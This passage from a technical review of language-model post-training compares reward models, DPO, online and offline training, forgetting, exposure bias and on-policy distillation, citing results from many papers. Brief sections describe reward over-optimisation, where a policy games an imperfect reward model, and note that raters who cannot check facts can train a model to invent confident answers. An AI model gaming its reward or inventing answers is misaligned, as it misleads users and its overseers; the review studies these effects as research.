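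They found the same weakness, though less extreme, when they trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
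| Mathematics | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on new wording but not on new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, so explicit reward models do not always generalise better. Lin and colleagues may have found a more consistent advantage for explicit models because they mostly tested conversations, instructions and summaries.

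Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between scoring and writing may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but their results undermine the use of reward-model accuracy as evidence for that explanation. Swamy and colleagues argue from the lower accuracy of local reward models that these models must learn something more complicated, but sensitivity to wording would lower their accuracy in the same way.

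### When the reward model is wrong

As a policy is trained to maximise a reward model's scores, the scores keep rising while the quality of its responses first improves and then falls. This pattern, known as over-optimisation, shows that reward models do not fully learn what raters want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies it with a method introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2023. A large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of human raters, and researchers train smaller reward models on those labels. They then train a policy on a small model's scores and check its responses against the gold model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it.

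Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models with up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With one 44-million-parameter reward model and PPO, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the policy improve much less. They then trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. A KL penalty of 0.01 was then enough to prevent over-optimisation, with no noticeable loss of performance.

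The five models learned from the same comparisons, so their disagreement suggests that the comparisons did not determine how to score many of the responses the policy was moving toward. A reward model's advantage over a policy may therefore hold only for responses fairly similar to those in its training data. Swamy and colleagues optimized less strongly against their reward models. Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2.3 for their 25 samples and 8.4 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues went up to. This comparison is rough because training on the chosen samples can move the policy further than choosing alone.

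Over-optimisation shows a drawback of relying on simple rules. If a reward model learns that good summaries mention the main facts but not that they should avoid exaggerating them, reinforcement learning will optimise the policy for an incomplete rule, and more samples will not correct it. This does not show that fitting the policy directly would be better, because DPO, which does that, may have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues had already asked whether over-optimisation explained a slight decline late in their own DPO training.

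Shi and colleagues demonstrate this trade-off with GPT-2 Large. RLHF outperformed online DPO when they used an accurate reward model but froze half of the policy network's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, because it learned directly from the preference labels, which the reward model was too limited to represent.

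## Training on the model's own samples

In *Aletheia*, GRPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin without a learned reward model. One remaining difference in such experiments is that the online method trains the policy on responses it has just written. This may be what helps, whether a person, a reward model or a program scores the responses.

The claim is about samples from the current policy, so text the model wrote at some earlier point doesn't necessarily count. How on-policy a method is depends on how often it samples. REINFORCE draws new samples for every update, expert iteration draws them once per round, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws them only once, at the start.

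Fresh samples could help in five ways, any of which could be true without the others. They apply the scores to responses the policy now gives, including ones the original data do not cover. They may let the policy concentrate on some good responses instead of spreading its probability over all of them. They may keep the policy close to the starting model, so that it forgets less. They avoid demonstrations that assert facts the model does not know. They may also give the model practice at continuing from flawed prefixes, which could reduce exposure bias.

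### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and raters have compared only A and B. The two policies below have the same DPO loss because that loss depends only on A and B, and both policies have doubled the odds of A against B.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| First trained policy | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20% | 0.05 |
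| Second trained policy | 2% | 1% | 97% | 1.43 |

The second trained policy nearly always gives C, a response that no rater has seen. The DPO loss doesn't push the policy toward C, but it doesn't prevent the shift either. In online training, C would appear in the samples as it became more common, so the reward model would score it and the KL penalty would count against it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a general version of this. Offline methods like DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover every response that any policy might give. For online reinforcement learning, the comparisons only have to cover responses from policies near the reference, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy near it.

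### Five explanations tested with one loss

If coverage explains the online advantage, an offline method should catch up once it has the online method's data. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four public sets of comparisons: Reddit summaries, conversations about helpfulness, conversations about harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs in place of human raters. The offline policies had 770 million parameters and trained on these pairs. For online training, a preference model of the same size as the policies learned from the pairs and labelled fresh samples.

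Both methods minimised the same loss, called IPO:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - c\right)^2.$$

DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two responses, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap $c$. The golden model then judged each policy against a fixed opponent.

A policy can win more often simply because it has moved further from the SFT model, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. Online training generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpfulness. The comparison favoured offline training, because its labels came directly from the golden model and the researchers tried many settings for it but only one for online training.

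They then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online data cover more responses | Save all the online data, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Preference models classify pairs better than policies do | Compare policies' accuracy on pairs with their win rates | Preference models were more accurate, but more accurate policies did not write better |
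| The fault lies in losses that contrast two responses | Use SFT on the preferred response, both offline and online | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Without the shuffling, offline training on the saved data would repeat the online run step for step. The shuffled data contain the same prompts, responses and labels, so only the order can explain the difference. Each response seems to help most when the policy is likely to write it. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

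These experiments support the coverage explanation more than the first row suggests. When the loss was SFT on the preferred response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. On two of the three tasks tested, larger policies trained on the shuffled data also came closer to online performance than smaller ones did. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for large models than for the small ones.

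In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues varied which models generated the offline pairs. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs generated by two later policies, even though the later policies' responses were better. Offline data thus helped most when they resembled what the policy would generate at the start of training.

### When good responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples matter. They began with an artificial problem in which each response is 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the exact reward is known. They used two rewards, one highest for responses the starting policy rarely gave and the other highest for responses it gave often. They repeatedly sampled responses from the policy and trained it on the best ones.

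Small, frequent batches worked better than large, infrequent ones under both rewards when the total number of samples was fixed. But old samples did much more harm when the best responses were rare at the start.

They then trained language models with PPO on three tasks where the reward depended only on length. A reward model had to learn this rule from comparisons. Each update used 64 responses, and the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the last of the four updates used text from a policy three updates old.

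| Task | What earns a high reward | How often the starting policy writes it | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest possible response | Rarely | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | A length near the average of 203 | Often | Almost none |
| Skew Length | The shortest possible response, with mostly very short responses in the comparisons | Rarely | Faster learning, with a larger gap than in Min Length |

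Fresher samples also raised the reward on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic instruction-following benchmark. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from comparisons labelled by a gold reward model.

The length tasks let the policy reach rare responses in steps. If its responses average 200 tokens, some samples will have 150, and once those are common, some will have 100. A mathematics problem with one correct answer and no partial credit has no such steps. The results therefore show that fresh samples help when good responses are rare but the policy can reach them through a series of slightly better ones.

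Using each sample for several updates also means training on old text. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. A method that runs SFT on the best samples improved with two updates but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that PPO tolerates this reuse because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much, while repeated SFT pulls the policy back toward the earlier version that generated them.

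### Concentrating on some good responses

SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in how they handle a choice between several good responses. SFT on responses from the ideal policy, $\pi^*$, minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, which is an average over the ideal policy's responses. Maximising the KL-penalised reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, which is an average over the trained policy's own responses. Lambert also describes the difference in terms of which distribution supplies the samples.

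Suppose a post can have a good summary in the first person, a good summary in the third person, or a garbled mixture of the two. The ideal policy gives each good summary a probability of 49% and the mixture 2%. Suppose also that the network is too limited to learn this policy and can learn only one of two others.

| Policy | First person | Mixture | Third person | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
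| Spread | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the spread policy, because it heavily penalises missing a response that the ideal policy often gives. This mode-covering behaviour produces a garbled summary a third of the time in this example. Reverse KL is mode-seeking and favours the concentrated policy, because it penalises writing what the ideal policy almost never writes but only slightly penalises leaving out one good summary.

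If the network could represent the ideal policy exactly, both divergences would be zero at that policy and the choice between them would not matter. The choice also matters because training stops before it reaches the optimum, and Tajwar and colleagues show that mode-seeking objectives move probability onto a subset of good responses faster. They find the same behaviour in some offline methods that lower the probability of bad responses, so fresh samples are not the only way to get this concentration. Concentration is a drawback when users want variety, since the concentrated policy almost never produces the third-person summary.

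### What samples add without new judgements

Swamy and colleagues are right that fresh samples labelled by a reward model contain no new information about the raters, but training on them can teach the policy how the raters' preferences apply to its own responses. Offline training applies the raters' choices only to the responses in the dataset. The reward model extends those choices to other responses, and sampling selects the ones the policy currently produces. This works only while the reward model is accurate on the new responses, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments its accuracy fell as the policy's responses moved away from those in the original comparisons.

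The policy's own samples also contain information about the policy, such as how it normally phrases things and which answers it can give. Both remaining mechanisms depend on this information, and comparisons of other models' responses contain much less of it.

### Learning a task without losing others

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and GRPO cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that one badly tuned run could not decide the result. Even without a KL penalty, GRPO improved performance on the new task while scores on older tasks hardly changed. When SFT reached similar scores on the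 new task, scores on older tasks fell much more.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, so "0" is a correct answer for a 4. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives even digits a total probability of 60%, including 40% for "4" and 5% for "0". The closest policy that is always correct keeps the even digits' probabilities in the same proportions, which raises "4" to 67%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. Demonstrations that always answer "0" are just as correct, but training on them leads to a policy with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$.

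They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model. SFT instead moves the model toward the demonstrations, however far they are from it. In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. With language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

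The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, but the theorem is about $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$. The theorem therefore does not quite prove that reinforcement learning minimises the best predictor. The difference was small in the digit experiment, where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$ still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

Models trained with SFT on demonstrations from the closest correct policy forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning is not essential if text that is already likely under the model is available. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct samples also resembled GRPO, so the reduced forgetting did not come from lowering the probability of bad responses.

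Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern when training on precise instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter Llama's gain on the trained task, then its average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

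| Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. GRPO's comparison of each score with the group's average wasn't essential either, since models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks this comparison, also forgot little.

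As a baseline, Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. According to *RL's Razor*, such responses come from the closest correct policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 when trained with GRPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was also much larger, at 39.3 against 4.1 for GRPO. It probably fitted the particular samples it saw instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues drew new samples at the start of each pass over the data, SFT forgot little or nothing and still matched ordinary SFT on the trained task.

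Distance from the starting model does not fully explain forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the two was 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points after training on general knowledge moved it by 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown moved it by 34.9. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that moved almost equally far, by another measure of distance, but kept 83% and 95% of their old performance.

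It may matter more which tokens training changes. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the demonstration contradicts a confident prediction by the model. These tokens produce large updates and rarely occur in the model's own samples. Leaving them out of the SFT loss almost eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because training also fits their style.

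Mode-seeking could increase forgetting, since a policy that concentrates on the new task could abandon everything else. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with a single curve lost slightly more of the old knowledge under reverse KL than under forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). With two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the old knowledge. Language models are probably closer to the two-curve case, but the simulation gave the policy a separate curve for new knowledge from the start. When the new task was further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

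SFT's reputation for forgetting also depends on how researchers choose their settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less than people think, and that choosing settings only for the best score on the new task causes severe forgetting even in a method that trains the model on its own samples. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then never reached the same score on the new task.

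### Making demonstrations sound like the model

If training on text close to the model's own helps, developers could rewrite demonstrations to be more like that text before SFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests this could work. Demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own text was probably more like the demonstrations.

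In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) do this rewriting by repeated sampling. They give the model a question, an expert solution and the beginning of a response, and the model continues the response in its own words. They then cut the response at a random point, have the model write a new continuation, and either keep or reject it. The selection rule favours versions that the model would be likely to write without seeing the solution, after correcting for how likely the rewriting step was to propose each one. They repeat the cutting and rewriting 10 times per block of text, then run ordinary SFT on the results.

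They tested the method on chemistry with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter one. The "other tasks" figures are averages over abilities that the training did not target.

| Training | Chemistry | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8% | 52.0% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
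| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3% | 55.8% | – | – |
| GRPO | – | – | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| SFT after repeated sampling | 66.0% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% |

SFT on the rewritten solutions beat GRPO by 3.8 points in mathematics, with no reward during training and no new samples from the changing policy. The size of this lead is uncertain because Karan and colleagues tuned the SFT runs but used default settings for GRPO. Text rewritten for a different model worked badly, so the benefit did not come simply from clearer solutions. On medical questions, a method that trains on fresh samples, guided by a copy of the model that sees the expert answer, did slightly better (46.6% against 45.8%).

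Rewriting has an advantage when the model cannot solve a problem alone. The expert solution gives the model the knowledge to reach an answer it would almost never sample, and the model then puts that solution in its own words.

### Facts the model does not know

Demonstrations can also contain facts that the model has never learned. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, presents an argument about this, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The argument applies to questions the model must answer from memory, not to summaries of a text it is given.

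Suppose a demonstration gives the birth year of an obscure chemist. If the model has already learned the year, SFT trains it to answer questions using what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may memorise this one answer, which helps little with other questions, or it may learn a more general habit of stating a plausible year whenever someone asks for one. Even an accurate demonstration can have this effect, because the problem depends on what the model has already learned.

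In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and invented ones usually get low scores. Whether it learns to answer "I don't know" depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nothing, guessing has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Training can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes produces it, so Goldberg suggests teaching this by SFT first.

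Goldberg says that this argument provably holds, but experiments would have to show whether a model memorises an unknown fact or learns to invent facts. Commenters on his post object that training all of a network's weights might simply teach it the new facts. One also points out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than its RLHF models. But Ouyang and colleagues measured invention on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, which weakens the objection because Goldberg's argument excludes such tasks.

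The argument also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Developers could ask the model each question several times, keep the demonstrations for questions it can already answer, and replace the other demonstrated answers with "I don't know". This would be SFT, but it would still use the model's samples to find out which questions it can answer. Both methods need a scorer who can recognise a false answer. Raters who cannot check a birth year may prefer a confident invention to "I don't know", and reinforcement learning would then teach the model to make up answers.

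## Exposure bias and recovery from the model's own mistakes

During SFT, a model only continues the demonstrator's text. When it writes a response itself, the earlier tokens are its own and may contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that was never trained to continue from a mistake may follow one with more mistakes.

Suppose a model begins its summary of the beach post with "Taking my girlfriend of 3 years to the beach". The poster is going on a first date, so this is wrong, and the most natural continuation moves even further from the post. SFT on the poster's summary never shows the model such a beginning. During RLHF, the model writes some bad beginnings itself, and the reward model scores the resulting summaries.

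The exposure bias explanation covers only mistakes earlier in the same response, so it is narrower than the claim that training on the model's own samples helps. A one-token answer has no earlier tokens to get wrong, but training on fresh samples from the model could still improve coverage or reduce forgetting. Demonstrations the model didn't write can also train it to recover, if they contain mistakes followed by corrections.

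### How fast mistakes can multiply

The theory comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines can copy an expert's behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the imitator errs at step $t$ in a situation the expert would be in. Until its first mistake, the imitator stays in such situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. At worst, every step from then on goes wrong. With $\varepsilon$ for the average of the $\varepsilon_t$, the expected extra cost is at most

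$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The imitator performs the task, and an expert gives the right action for every situation the imitator reached. The imitator then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Its training data come to include the situations its own mistakes lead to.

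The bound for an imitator trained this way depends on $\varepsilon$, its error rate in the situations it gets into itself. The derivation starts with the expert controlling all $T$ steps, then hands them to the imitator one at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, and it adds at most $u$, the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After $T$ handovers, the expected extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows linearly with $T$ as long as $u$ stays fixed.

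If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, about 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one. How much this matters depends on how a mistake affects the tokens after it.

| Effect of a mistake | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|
| Only that token is wrong | 0.5 |
| 10 tokens are wrong, including the first | About 5 |
| Every token from then on is wrong | About 107 |

The linear bound gives 0.5 for $u = 1$ and 5 for $u = 10$. The quadratic bound gives 250 because it counts each mistake as 500 wrong tokens. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the number of mistakes grows quadratically, and its formula gives about 92 wrong tokens here.

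Short responses give a model far fewer chances to make a mistake and then build on it. At an error rate of one per thousand tokens, only about 5% of 48-token summaries would contain any mistake. Exposure bias therefore cannot explain much of the strong preference that Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries from feedback-trained models, unless their supervised models made mistakes far more often than that.

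### When imitation does not get worse with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is not inherent in imitation. The older analysis starts from the average error per step, but the SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which gives the log-probability of the whole response. Minimising it fits the distribution over whole responses. With $n$ demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies the network can represent and $\delta$ for the chance that the guarantee fails,

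$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$. If each response earns a score between 0 and 1, the learned policy's average score is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's. The length of the response appears nowhere.

This is consistent with the 500-token example. An average error of 0.1% per token can mean that 39% of responses contain a mistake, or that 0.1% of responses are entirely wrong. The new analysis puts an upper bound on the share of responses that contain any mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over tokens, the error rate per token must therefore fall as the demonstrations get longer.

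The result needs three conditions, and language models clearly meet only two of them.

- **Shared parameters.** The same network must choose the token at every position, so that longer responses do not give it more to learn. Language models work this way.
- **A bounded total score.** The score for a whole response must not grow with its length. This holds when a rater or program gives one verdict. If every wrong token costs a point, the loss can still grow quadratically when the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do.
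- **Realizability.** Some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce the demonstrator exactly. This is doubtful when a model imitates many people, and when a small model imitates a much larger one.

The formula also shows how error depends on length but gives no useful limit on its size. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters and 13,000 demonstrations, the number that Ouyang and colleagues had, it limits the squared distance to about 12 million, when the largest possible value is 2. Foster and colleagues' experiments are more informative. Performance did not fall with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, and it was mostly independent of length in small language models, though those results were less clear.

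Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that exposure bias can return without realizability, when the network is too limited to represent the demonstrator exactly. If the best policy the network can represent has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, next-token training can find one whose squared distance grows as $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Ignoring constants, a squared distance of 0.001 could become about 0.5 over 500 tokens. They also prove that every method that minimises a sum of token-level losses has this weakness in the worst case. This includes online methods such as DAgger, so training on the model's own prefixes is not guaranteed to prevent the problem.

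### Whether a model can recover

DAgger's bound improves on the quadratic one only if mistakes are easy to repair. A driver who drifts can steer back into the lane, but a language model normally cannot delete a token. If the score depends on the whole text being accurate, no continuation can make up for a false first sentence, so training can only help by making the first mistake rarer.

If only the final answer counts, a model can correct a mistake by writing that its last step was wrong and redoing it. A 48-token summary is too short for this, but models that write reasoning traces of several thousand tokens often do it. SFT on those traces can teach the habit too, because they contain both mistakes and corrections. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the worst-case quadratic growth in error for models that learn from a stronger model's reasoning, and also proposes backtracking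 as the remedy.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measured how long a model's mathematical reasoning remains repairable. They took attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had a better model continue. When the better model took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the original model's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. Attempts this long probably come from problems where the model was already struggling, so ordinary responses may stay repairable for longer.

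### An early measurement

Researchers had argued for years about whether exposure bias mattered in practice. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured it in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia to approximate an ideal model, and compared GPT-2's error on its own continuations with its error on the original text.

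The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, as the theory predicts. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not reflect this growth because it only tests predictions on correct prefixes.

But the growth was small compared with the worst case, in which compounding would multiply the error in a 500-token text by about 500. When GPT-2 always chose its most likely token, compounding increased the error by 61%. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities cut the increase to 39% and sharply reduced repetition, with no retraining. Part of the problem therefore came from how the model chose its tokens, not from how it was trained. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and had no instruction training, so these figures are weak evidence about a modern SFT model.

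### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Ordinary distillation is SFT on the teacher's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher grades every token, much as the expert does in DAgger. The reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

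If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is +0.18.

Distillation is the cleanest available test of exposure bias because the same teacher can supervise both off-policy and on-policy training, and the on-policy version needs no human judgement, learned reward model or score for the whole response. The test is imperfect because the two methods usually minimise different KL divergences, and training on the student's own text may cause less forgetting.

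Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT on 400,000 prompts with responses from a larger model brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The lab did not run SFT long enough to reach 70%, but extrapolated from the earlier SFT results and estimated that it would take about 2 million prompts. If the trend holds, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation that SFT would need, or a thirtieth if one counts generating the larger model's responses.

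The work followed a result from Qwen3's developers, who had compared the method with reinforcement learning.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The two additional stages, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, both train the student on its own prefixes, so exposure bias cannot explain the gap between them. On-policy distillation learns from a teacher that grades each token, whereas reinforcement learning has one reward per response. Either stage's gain over ordinary distillation could come partly from training on the student's own prefixes, but the table doesn't include further SFT with the same amount of computation for comparison.

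In an example of such training from Thinking Machines Lab, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which answers the question correctly on its own, gives low grades to the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what the student has already written. The student therefore learns to avoid starting a wrong line of reasoning, but this grading does not train it to correct itself once it has started one.

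### When the teacher continues the mistake

Work from 2026 found cases where this weakness, among others, makes on-policy distillation fail. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes training a capable student only on problems it got wrong, with no SFT first. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell. When a prefix contains an error, the teacher's most likely next token may continue that error. Supervising the student directly from the reference solutions did not fix the problem, so flawed prefixes may not be the only cause.

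*ADWIN* (2026) calls a related problem "reversed exposure bias". As the student's response gets longer, the teacher has to judge text that it would rarely generate itself, and its predictions become less certain. An SFT model faces a similar problem when it has to continue text unlike its demonstrations.

Li and colleagues found the same decline with length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with response limits ranging from 500 to 15,000 tokens, and 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. Training became unstable late in the run at 10,000 and 15,000. With the 15,000-token limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of responses, then progressively closer to the beginnings. This remedy is least reliable in long responses, where exposure bias should matter most.

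*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) paired a teacher of 30 billion parameters with a student of 1.7 billion. Late in a response, the teacher's predictions still differed from the student's, but its grades no longer showed a clear contrast between better and worse tokens. The student's average on five benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 40.1% when training left out the grades after the point where this contrast dropped. Cutting off the grades at random points worked less well.

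The choice of teacher also matters. Li and colleagues' student closed over 80% of the gap to a teacher of its own size trained with reinforcement learning, but learned nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. In another pair of models, on-policy distillation worked much better after SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's responses, which made the student's text more like the teacher's. This off-policy step prepared the student to benefit from training on its own prefixes.

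### Well-tuned SFT catches up

If exposure bias were a large handicap, on-policy distillation should beat even a carefully tuned SFT baseline. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of each model into specialists, for example in mathematics or agentic tasks, and then distilled the specialists into one student. SFT used only the specialists' successful responses, and each method had its own learning rate.

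SFT and on-policy distillation recovered nearly the same share of the specialists' gains. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT recovered 98.2% on a mixture of tasks and 99.0% on agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours for training on the mixture and 23.1 times as many on the agent tasks, not counting the compute used to generate the specialists' responses for SFT. The specialists began as copies of the student, so the student's network can represent each of them exactly. Foster and colleagues' theory predicts that SFT should do well in this case.

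Xie and colleagues also re-ran four published comparisons, tuning the learning rates and using successful teacher responses for SFT. The teacher was larger than the student in three of the four.

| Student and task | Published lead of on-policy distillation | Lead in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters: mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 billion: grade-school mathematics | 6.6 points | 2.8 points |
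| 3 billion: household tasks in a text game | 34.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 billion: competition mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 points | 0.1 points |

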